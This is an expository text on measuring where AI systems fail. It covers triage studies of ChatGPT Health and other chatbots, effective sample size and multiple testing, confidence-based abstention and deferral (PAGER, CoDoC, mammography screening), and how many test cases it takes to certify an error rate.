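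They wrote 30 scenarios, such as a sore throat or a growing mole. Each had one version with only symptoms and medical history and another that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 prompts with one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

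Three doctors decided which answers were right. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The table shows results for the other half, each of which had a single right answer.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
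| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The paper's abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reproduces, places the most dangerous failures in "non-urgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports these figures as failure rates, but they are the shares of correct answers. The failure rate for non-urgent cases is therefore 65%, not 35%.

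The table seems to show two failure regimes, one at each end of the urgency scale. Neither would help a user as it stands, because the user is asking ChatGPT Health to judge urgency.

For non-urgent cases, the study does link failure to something users can check beforehand, which is whether they have measurements to report. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95% of responses to non-urgent vignettes that gave only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when the vignettes included measurements. Excessive caution also appeared in all four scenarios, from 13 of 32 responses about a sore throat to 31 of 32 about rectal bleeding, though four scenarios are a small sample.

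### Four vignettes behind the 52%

The figure for emergencies drew far more attention but has a narrower basis. In the paper's peer review file, a reviewer pointed out that the emergency department was the single right answer in only four vignettes. Each describes either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Vignette | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|
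| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 (52%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health often listed the warning signs in its explanation, then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

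In response to the reviewer, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health answered all 128 prompts correctly. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged (advised too little urgency) in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. Neither this figure nor the 52% for the original two conditions estimates how often it misses emergencies in general, because the conditions were not a random sample of the emergencies users describe. The additional test also took place more than two weeks after the main one, possibly on a different version of the product.

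Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is developing. This failure regime is plausible and more useful than "emergencies", but they proposed it after seeing which cases failed. It also fits asthma much better than ketoacidosis. Ketoacidosis worsens over time too, yet ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 27 of 32 responses.

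The asthma failure is too consistent to be chance. What remains uncertain is whether it extends beyond these two descriptions of one patient.

### Effective sample size

The same reviewer remarked that the design had not really tested ChatGPT Health 960 times, since the variations had little effect on its answers. The *effective sample size* expresses this objection as a number. If n responses come in groups of m, it is

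n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between responses in the same group. At r = 0, responses in a group are no more alike than responses from different groups, and every one counts in full. At r = 1, all responses in a group are the same, so a group is worth a single response.

The 64 emergency responses came in groups of 16. If r is near 1, they are equivalent to about 64/16 = 4 independent responses. The counts in the table above give an r of about 0.6, which makes the responses equivalent to about six independent ones. Grouping them by condition instead, with 32 responses per condition, gives about three. An estimate of r from so few groups is rough, but by any of these figures the responses provide much less evidence than 64 independent ones would.

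If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would be 39% to 64%. With six independent responses, three of them failures, it would be 12% to 88%.

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) accounted for this kind of grouping in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave 15 chatbots the same 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5%. Treating the responses as independent would give an interval of about 4% to 8%. The published interval, which accounts for the repeated vignettes and chatbots, is 1.8% to 15.9%.

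Repeating a case in many variants still has a use, because it shows whether irrelevant details change the answer. It just can't replace a wider range of cases. (How many independent cases a safety limit requires is a separate question.)

### The same vignettes in four formats

According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The study's prompts told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, pick a letter and state its confidence, even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues examined how much this format mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they used six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

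The team presented one variant of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats. Two formats kept the original wording, and two used a rewrite that gave the same facts in a patient's style. A doctor compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then assigned letters to the free-text answers.

| Wording | Form of answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergencies |
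|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84% | 21% |

Overall accuracy differed by less than six percentage points between formats, but under-triage of the emergencies varied threefold.

The 50% figure does not mean that the models told half of these patients to wait. Every answer scored as under-triage received a C rather than a lower letter. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no letter for this advice. The two language models that scored the answers were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so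 they often chose C.

Scoring such answers is uncertain. The two language models disagreed on 11.5% of the free-text answers in the patient's style. For ketoacidosis without measurements, one counted 3 of 12 answers as sending the patient to the emergency department and the other counted 6. A doctor also labelled a small sample chosen to include many difficult answers, and agreed with both language models on only 4 of 23. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned the answer key. The three doctors in the original study had cited asthma guidelines to support sending the asthma patient to the emergency department at once, but this doctor did not think that was necessary.

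These results are evidence against using 52% as a general failure rate for chatbots, but they don't rule out a real failure in ChatGPT Health, which the replication didn't test. They only partly support OpenAI's objection, because the format closest to a real conversation had the highest measured rate of under-triage.

The two studies are hard to compare directly because the replication used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies (25%), but for asthma without measurements, it was the only variant of the 16 that ChatGPT Health had answered correctly. Using one variant can also hide weaknesses in other models. In a separate test with all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in all eight where nobody played down the symptoms, but in only one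 of the eight where somebody did. The original team was therefore right to vary such details, even though they had little effect on how ChatGPT Health handled emergencies.

The replication's own emergency rates also depend on those four vignettes. With the original prompt, 8 of 48 responses failed, all on the asthma vignette without measurements. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compared each vignette with itself across formats, so they have good evidence that format changes the measured result for these cases, but four cases can't establish how much it would change the result for emergencies in general.

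### Forced letters against free text

The same team found the largest effect of format in a smaller experiment, using an asthma scenario they had written. They kept the content fixed and asked each model 25 times to answer with a letter and 25 times to answer in free text. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

| Model | Letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
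| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

In one scenario, asking models to answer with a letter created failures in three of them. Twenty-five repetitions show that the effect is stable in that scenario, but not whether it occurs in others. On the original study's vignettes, rewritten in the patient's style, asking for a letter reduced under-triage from 50% to 21%. After this result, Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

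Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the source of this effect inside three small open models. With the vignettes in the patient's style, free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B. It lowered accuracy by 10 points for Gemma 3 12B and by 7 for Qwen3-8B, though the Qwen3-8B difference could be chance.

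The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to identify the vignettes for which emergency care was an acceptable answer. Using activations from the description of the case, these classifiers had AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. They did worse with activations from the point where the model was about to choose a letter. This suggests that the models encoded urgency about equally well in both formats, and that the difference between the formats arose mainly when the models turned that information into an answer.

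A failure caused by the answer format is still a real failure if the product uses that format. If a hospital's software makes a model choose from four lettered options, patients will receive the option it chooses, even if the model would have given good advice in prose. The description of an operating domain should therefore include the answer format, and testers should use the format that users will see. Multiple-choice results become misleading when someone applies them to a chatbot that replies in prose, or vice versa.

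### Searching many slices

Chance can also produce a false failure regime, especially when a program searches through many slices. A significance test at the 5% level flags a harmless slice 5% of the time. Someone who tests 100 harmless slices should expect about five false positives, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 slices must be significant at the 0.05% level. This makes small but real regimes harder to detect. Another approach is to search half of the data for possible failure regimes and test only the strongest candidates on the other half.

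Ramaswamy and colleagues corrected for their eight planned comparisons using Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven and so on. Only one effect remained significant. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13% of responses when friends or family played down the symptoms and in 3% when they did not.

Their breakdown by medical specialty was not a planned comparison. It shows under-triage in 87.5% of responses about lung disease, but its only lung scenario is the asthma attack. The researchers note that most specialties have too few vignettes for a comparison.

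Correcting for many tests does not help if each test counts repeated responses as independent. In one scenario involving suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with the number of a suicide crisis line in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. A standard test gives p < 0.001, which would survive correction for dozens of comparisons. But the 32 responses came from two vignettes, so they could not show that laboratory results generally suppress the banner.

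After a reviewer asked for more cases, the team extended the test to seven scenarios. The pattern reversed in one of the other scenarios, where the banner appeared in all 16 variants with laboratory results but in only seven without them. The team dropped the simple explanation and reported that the banner was unpredictable. That conclusion is well supported, since ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered the banner.

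Their further claim, that the banner appeared more often when patients described no specific method of suicide, is weaker. In the supplement, the banner appeared in 25 of 128 responses (20%) when patients described no method and in 16 of 96 (17%) when they described one. A single scenario accounted for all 16 appearances with a method, and another accounted for 23 of the 25 without one.

### Checks on a suspected regime

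Five checks can separate a real failure regime from most of these artefacts.

1. Fix the definition of the region, the right answers and the scoring rules before running the system.
2. Test fresh cases that played no part in suggesting the region, and make them different cases, not more variants of the same ones.
3. Include matched cases outside the region, similar in other respects, to show whether the error rate is really higher inside it.
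4. Vary the wording and the form of the answer, including the form that the product uses.
5. Run the same cases on other models.

The last check helps locate the cause of a failure, but it can't show whether a regime is real for a particular product, because a weakness may belong to one model alone. If nearly every model is marked wrong on a case, as with asthma without measurements in the replication, the models may share a weakness or the answer key may be wrong. Doctors should review the key before the failure is attributed to the models.

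Several studies have applied some of these checks to the patterns in the ChatGPT Health study. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues report that OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. All of its failures were on vignettes without measurements, whereas ChatGPT Health did slightly worse on emergencies when measurements were included. Missing measurements may therefore mark a failure regime for emergencies in OpenEvidence but not in ChatGPT Health, although both results come from the same two conditions.

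The psychiatric study did not find the same pattern of failure at both ends of the scale. Its 15 chatbots were most accurate on emergencies (94%) and least accurate on cases that needed an assessment within a week (20%). They were just as accurate on emergencies when they answered in free text (96%), so the high accuracy did not result from forcing them to answer with a letter. Like ChatGPT Health, the chatbots often recommended too much urgency for routine cases (54%). This supports the finding of excessive caution about minor problems with new cases and other models, though the cases came from a different branch of medicine.

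Some indirect evidence supports the proposed failure regime of emergencies that are still developing. In the chatbots' explanations for the 23 missed emergencies, Weilnhammer and colleagues often found that the chatbot had identified a severe deterioration but cited the absence of an obvious sign, such as active suicidal intent. ChatGPT Health similarly treated the asthma patient's full sentences as reassuring. But these explanations come only from failures, so they can't show whether errors are more common when such signs are missing.

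A study of breathing problems gives some idea of how far the asthma result extends. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) fixed 150 questions, the right answers and the scoring rules before collecting free-text replies in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the 50 questions that described emergencies, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. On the other 100 questions, the rates work out at 3%, 6% and 9%, but some of those questions called only for care at home, so they could not be under-triaged.

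General chatbots therefore still mishandle some respiratory emergencies, but far less often than the 28 failures in 32 on the asthma vignettes. Xiao and colleagues did not divide the emergencies into classic and developing ones, so the narrower regime still needs a direct test. This could pair patients who can still speak in full sentences with patients who have the same condition but cannot, across perhaps dozens of conditions. Until someone runs that test, ChatGPT Health's asthma results justify warning people not to rely on it during an asthma attack, but they don't show which other emergencies need the same warning.

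## Can a system tell when a case lies outside its domain?

No list of failure regimes is complete, and a user may not notice that a case belongs to one on the list, so it would help if the system itself could flag cases outside its domain. Most attempts score each answer and withhold those with low scores. This reduces errors on the kinds of cases developers have tested, but some wrong answers still get very high scores.

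### Thresholds and the risk–coverage curve

*Selective prediction* means letting a system answer only when a score passes a threshold, and abstain otherwise. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on weighing the cost of an error against the cost of rejecting a case. For a score s(x) and a threshold τ,

coverage = P(s(x) ≥ τ) and selective risk = P(error | s(x) ≥ τ).

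Selective risk has the same form as the error rate in a region, except that the system's own score, rather than task features, determines which cases are included. The table ranks ten invented cases by confidence. Each row gives the result of answering that case and all those above it.

| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
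| 0.97 | Wrong | 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.95 | Right | 30% | 1 | 33% |
| 0.92 | Right | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.88 | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.74 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 0.66 | Right | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 0.45 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The *risk–coverage curve* plots the error rate against coverage. (PredictaBoard's accuracy-rejection curve carries the same information, but a separate assessor supplies the scores.) Reducing coverage from 100% to 60% cuts the error rate from 40% to 17%. A stricter threshold then raises the error rate, because the second most confident answer is wrong and remains while correct answers are rejected. The operator would have to reject nine of the ten cases to avoid that mistake.

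These scores have an AUROC of 0.75, so they rank successes above failures fairly well. Some studies, such as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), report the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage. Here those rates would be 25% and 33%, but neither would show that one of the errors had a confidence of 97%.

### Five kinds of signal

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The chance of being right that a model gives when asked | Ordinary use |
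| Token probabilities | How probable the model finds the words of its answer | The probabilities, which a provider may withhold |
| Agreement | How often repeated answers match | Ordinary use, several times per question |
| Distance from known data | How much a new case differs from the training cases | The training cases, and often the model's internals |
| Surprise at the input | How improbable the model finds the words of the question | Probabilities for the input |

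A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, but in the instruction-following tests described earlier it predicted success little better than chance. Token probabilities are not always available. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) had to exclude OpenAI's reasoning models from part of a medical study because OpenAI does not release token probabilities for those models.

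*Semantic entropy*, a common measure of agreement, groups answers by meaning. In its simplest form it is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all name the same drug and 0.61 if seven name one drug and three name another. A model that makes the same mistake every time also scores 0, so agreement can reveal variance but not bias.

A model's surprise at its input is available before it writes anything. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, measured it mainly through *surprisal*,

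surprisal(t) = −log₂ P(t | the preceding text),

so a token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. They combined this with related measures, such as how widely the model spreads its predictions for each next token. From these, a small classifier predicted whether the model would misread a sentence containing an idiom, a metaphor or a metonym (such as "Washington" for the US government).

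The classifier's F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that were errors with the share of errors that it flagged. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, F1 was between 6% and 34% on four of the five datasets. On the fifth it was 88%, about the same as for simpler measures of probability. The smallest models had much higher scores, but a high F1 is easier to get when a model is wrong more often. On one dataset, every method scored 98.9% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A classifier that flagged every case would get that score if the model were wrong 98% of the time.

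Mi and colleagues mostly got better predictions for Qwen2.5-14B when they measured surprise around the difficult phrase instead of averaging it over the sentence. But someone has to mark the phrase first, which is close to already knowing the failure regime.

### PAGER's three regimes

Regression models predict a number, such as the drag on a wing from its speed and angle. Distance from known data matters most for these models because they return a number for almost any input. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three situations.

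- *In distribution*: the training data cover cases like this one, such as a low speed at a steep angle.
- *Out of support*: the case belongs to the kind of input the model was built for, but to a part missing from the training data. The data might include high speeds and steep angles, but never together.
- *Out of distribution*: the case lies outside that kind of input altogether, such as a supersonic speed for a model of slower flight.

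Uncertainty alone doesn't separate these situations. One of the paper's test functions is x², except between about 2.25 and 3, where it is x² − 20. A model with no training data from that interval may continue the curve and predict 6.25 at x = 2.5, where the true value is −13.75. Thiagarajan and colleagues found low uncertainty in part of this interval despite substantial errors. Models are also sometimes uncertain about unfamiliar cases but extrapolate to them well.

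PAGER therefore adds a second score. The model learns to predict each case from a training example, called an anchor, and the difference between the two. The first score, uncertainty, is how much the prediction varies from one anchor to another. For the second, *non-conformity*, PAGER uses the new case as the anchor, predicts training examples whose true values are known, and takes the largest error. In the x² example, this error can reveal a failure even when the model's predictions for the new case agree across anchors.

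PAGER then divides a batch of cases into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter on each score, and combines them.

| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

In a test on rotated photographs, 10.4% of the images that PAGER placed in its two safest groups were among the 20% with the largest errors. Sorting by uncertainty alone gave 13.5%, and random sorting would give 20%. Sorting by distance from the training data can do worse than random. On a drug-target dataset with a gap in the training values, the figure was 29% for DataSUITE, which checks only whether the inputs look consistent with the training data, and 9% for PAGER.

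These groups are relative to the batch, so a quarter of the cases will count as having low uncertainty even if the model is unreliable on all of them. "Low risk" therefore does not mean that the error is below any fixed limit. PAGER is most useful where a safe alternative is available. LLNL, the US national laboratory where researchers developed it, describes a planned use in simulations, where the program would run the full physics calculation in place of any flagged prediction.

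### Red herrings in an economics exam

A signal that a case lies outside a system's domain should change when the system becomes more likely to get the case wrong. Akimitsu tested this in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) with 60 unpublished graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with a red herring, an irrelevant passage that left the answer unchanged, and posed both versions with and without a request for an explanation. Thirty-eight language models answered each of the four forms five times, giving about 45,400 graded answers.

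The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from about 59% to 46%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as the others. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the loss from the red herring.

Akimitsu also asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. These ratings correlated only weakly (−0.185) with accuracy on the original problems. The table uses the paper's results to show what would happen if each model answered only the problems whose original version it had rated easiest.

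| Highest rating answered | Coverage | Error rate, original | Error rate, with red herring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 26% | 33% | 51% |
| 6.5 | 55% | 33% | 49% |
| 7.5 | 83% | 35% | 49% |
| No limit | 100% | 40% | 53% |

The ratings help on the original problems, mainly by excluding the hardest ones, but they hardly help when a red herring is added. Rating the altered versions would probably not have solved this, since models rated them slightly easier on average (by 0.18 points, which could be due to chance).

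Akimitsu concludes that red herrings do the most damage where a model is most confident. They reduced accuracy by 18 points on the problems rated easiest and by six on those rated hardest. But models had never solved 42% of the hardest-rated problems even without a red herring, so accuracy on those could not fall. The trend weakened when Akimitsu excluded problems that a model never or rarely solved. The evidence that the ratings give little protection against red herrings is stronger than the evidence that red herrings do more damage when a model is more confident.

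Agreement between answers would not have given a clear warning either. On average, models repeated their answers about as consistently with the red herring as without it, although those that reason by default became slightly less consistent. This is a limited test, because Akimitsu used the setting that minimises random variation between answers, and agreement-based methods normally rely on that variation.

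Machcha and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed essential facts from medical exam questions. Removing the facts raised the models' measured uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of this difference may be automatic, because the measure counts how many options remain plausible and the abstain option adds one to the list. Still, accurate models often answered without the information they needed.

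### Errors that leave no trace in a model's uncertainty

Better use of a model's own probabilities may not solve this. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared open language models with a stronger reference model, token by token. The disagreement over a possible next token x is

δ(x) = ln p_model(x) − ln p_reference(x).

Averaged over the tokens that the model might choose, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

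E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ].

The model's entropy, a standard measure of its uncertainty, appears only in the first part. Suppose the model gives two possible tokens a 50% chance each. Its entropy is the same whether the reference model also gives each 50% or gives one of them 99%, but Var[δ] is 0 in the first case and about 5.3 in the second. Calculating Var[δ] therefore requires the reference model's probabilities as well as the model's own.

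This second part made up 31% of the squared disagreement in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and 49% in one with 14 billion. Squared disagreement is not an error rate, so the 49% figure does not mean that half of the larger model's mistakes are undetectable.

In Chakrabarti's results on long factual answers, a model's uncertainty rose at its first false claim and fell back within about one token, while its disagreement with the reference model lasted longer. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. A threshold on semantic entropy would therefore tend to catch the first false claim more easily than those that follow it.

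This comparison covers only false claims, so it can't show how well semantic entropy separates them from true ones. The models were also fairly small and ran without a reasoning mode. But the argument is a reason to check long answers against something outside the model, such as a search or another model.

### What thresholds and deferral can achieve

Thresholds still reduce errors when the score suits the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) used small open models' judgments of their own answers as scores. With these scores, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer 46% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge at a 10% error rate. It could answer only about 1% at that error rate when the score was the average log-probability of its answers.

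On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, total log-probability worked better than self-checking, with error rates of 37.5% at 80% coverage and 25.7% at 50%. The best score for one kind of work may be a poor choice for another, so an operator has to test a score on the kind of work it will filter.

*Learned deferral* builds this test into the system by comparing the AI with the person who would otherwise decide. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes an early medical example, CoDoC. It learns from past cases, typically a few hundred, each with the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis. From these, CoDoC learns at which scores the AI was more accurate than the clinician. It accepts the AI's decision at those scores, which are usually very low or very high, and sends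 the other cases to a clinician.

On a large set of past UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with common clinical workflows, without missing more cancers. In simulations, it cut the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. It does not require calibrated scores, because it learns what each range of scores has meant in past cases. But it cannot distinguish between two cases with the same score, so a cancer with a score near 0 would still pass as healthy.

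A later trial tested a simpler rule on 31,301 women attending screening. Allegretto explains in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the software passed low-risk examinations as normal, and radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. According to the abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer (2026), this reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. It also increased the rate of recall for more tests by 14.8%, so it did not meet the trial's criterion for being no worse than standard reading on that measure.

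Retrospective studies such as CoDoC's usually assume that clinicians treat a deferred case as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who treated written cases of respiratory failure, each with up to three causes. The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong AI prediction and only a few correct ones, so they separated wrong from correct predictions far better than a real confidence score could.

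For the affected conditions, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the predictions and 55% when the AI deferred to them. Deferral raised the rate of missed treatments from 31% to 42%. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. This effect might be smaller with CoDoC, which defers a whole case instead of one prediction among several.

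### Combining scores with written limits

A written operating domain can exclude cases regardless of their score. The mammography software in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* does not assess women with breast implants, examinations with missing or extra views, or images below 3,000 × 2,000 pixels. Such rules reduce coverage. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study, the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out 10.4% of examinations.

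Within these limits, a score can pick out doubtful cases that no rule describes, such as a scan that is unusual in a way nobody anticipated. An operator can also treat a rising share of low scores as a warning that the incoming cases have changed. Written rules can cover some weaknesses of scores. For example, if a model tends to answer even when essential facts are missing, the operator can require those facts before anyone runs the model.

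A threshold can't replace the written limits, because its error rate is an average and can be low even when wrong answers get high scores in a failure regime. Raising the threshold may not help, since it can remove the reliable answers first, as in the table of ten cases.

The threshold is also least reliable on unfamiliar cases, where nobody has checked what a high score means. An operator should therefore apply the written conditions before the threshold, and measure the error rate of accepted answers separately in each region of the domain.

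## How much testing justifies calling a region safe?

A region isn't necessarily safe just because testing found no errors there. A system that errs once in 100 cases will handle 50 cases without a mistake about 60% of the time. The number of cases an operator needs to test depends on the highest error rate they can accept and how confident they must be that the true rate is below it.

### Tests without a failure

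Suppose the true error rate in a region is p, and a tester draws n independent cases from it at random. The system gets them all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out any error rate at which such a clean result would be very unlikely, usually meaning a probability below 5%. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 cases without an error, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The exact requirement is 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a system whose error rate is at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time.

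Drug safety experts call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, including in subgroups defined by age or gender.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to tests that try to make a language model produce harmful answers. If none of the 520 prompts in the benchmark AdvBench succeeds, the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. This is useful evidence about common harms but not about rare ones. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would pass the test 59% of the time, and one that does so once in 2,000 would pass 77% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish them.

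The calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system handles in use and are independent of each other. Sixteen variants of one patient count as far fewer than 16 separate patients, as the effective sample size showed.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. The table gives how many cases are needed to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and how often two systems that meet the limit would pass.

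| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Passes if the true rate is 0.5% | Passes if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A system with half the permitted error rate would fail each of these tests more often than it passed. To have a good chance of passing, a system needs an error rate several times lower than the limit. Looser limits require fewer cases, but the number grows in a similar way as more failures are allowed. For a limit of 5% at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of policies for controlling simulated robots, gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs for zero, one, two and three allowed failures.

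The tester must choose a row before testing starts. Someone who plans for 299 cases, sees one failure and extends the test to 473 gives the system a second chance. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### The cost of finer regions

The more regions are tested, the more likely it is that an unsafe one passes by chance. If 20 regions all have error rates of 1% and each is tested separately, at 95% confidence, for an error rate below 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall confidence at 95% by allowing each test only a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing the system. Each region then needs 597 test cases without an error, because 0.99ⁿ first falls below 0.0025 at n = 597.

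| Regions | Confidence needed in each | Cases per region | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 299 | 299 |
| 5 | 99% | 459 | 2,295 |
| 20 | 99.75% | 597 | 11,940 |
| 100 | 99.95% | 757 | 75,700 |

The correction only doubles the sample for each of 20 regions. Most of the extra cost comes from having to test every region separately.

Smaller regions can follow the true pattern of failures more closely. In the first worked example, the operator could keep the ordinary cases only by separating them from the unusual ones. But the same data support weaker claims about smaller regions. If a system gets 3,000 cases right, the tester can claim an overall error rate below 0.1%. If those cases are divided equally among 20 regions, the tester can claim only that the rate in every region is below 3.9%.

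It therefore makes sense to split a region only where earlier data suggest that error rates differ, and then to certify each part on new cases. Rare regions need deliberate sampling, because if a region contains 1% of all cases, a tester who samples at random will need about 60,000 cases to find 597 from it.

Comparing regions can take even more data than testing each against a limit. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating healthcare AI, estimates that testers need about 3,000 cases per subgroup to show that an AUROC gap of 0.06 exceeds a limit of 0.05.

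### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Systems that abstain when their confidence is low raise a similar problem. An operator could read a threshold off the risk–coverage curve, but the best-looking of many thresholds may owe its low error rate to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure that allows for this, called selection with guaranteed risk:

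1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training the model, and sort them by the model's confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle, and count the errors among the cases it accepts.
3. Calculate the highest error rate compatible with that count, using the exact binomial formula. (With no errors, this is the formula above.)
4. If the result is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
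5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time, and divide the permitted chance of a false guarantee equally among the attempts.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. About 5,000 photographs were enough to choose a threshold that kept the error rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence. The classifier then answered for 79% of new photographs and was wrong on 0.92% of those.

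The guarantee holds even if the confidence score ranks cases badly, but the procedure then accepts few cases or returns an error limit above the target.

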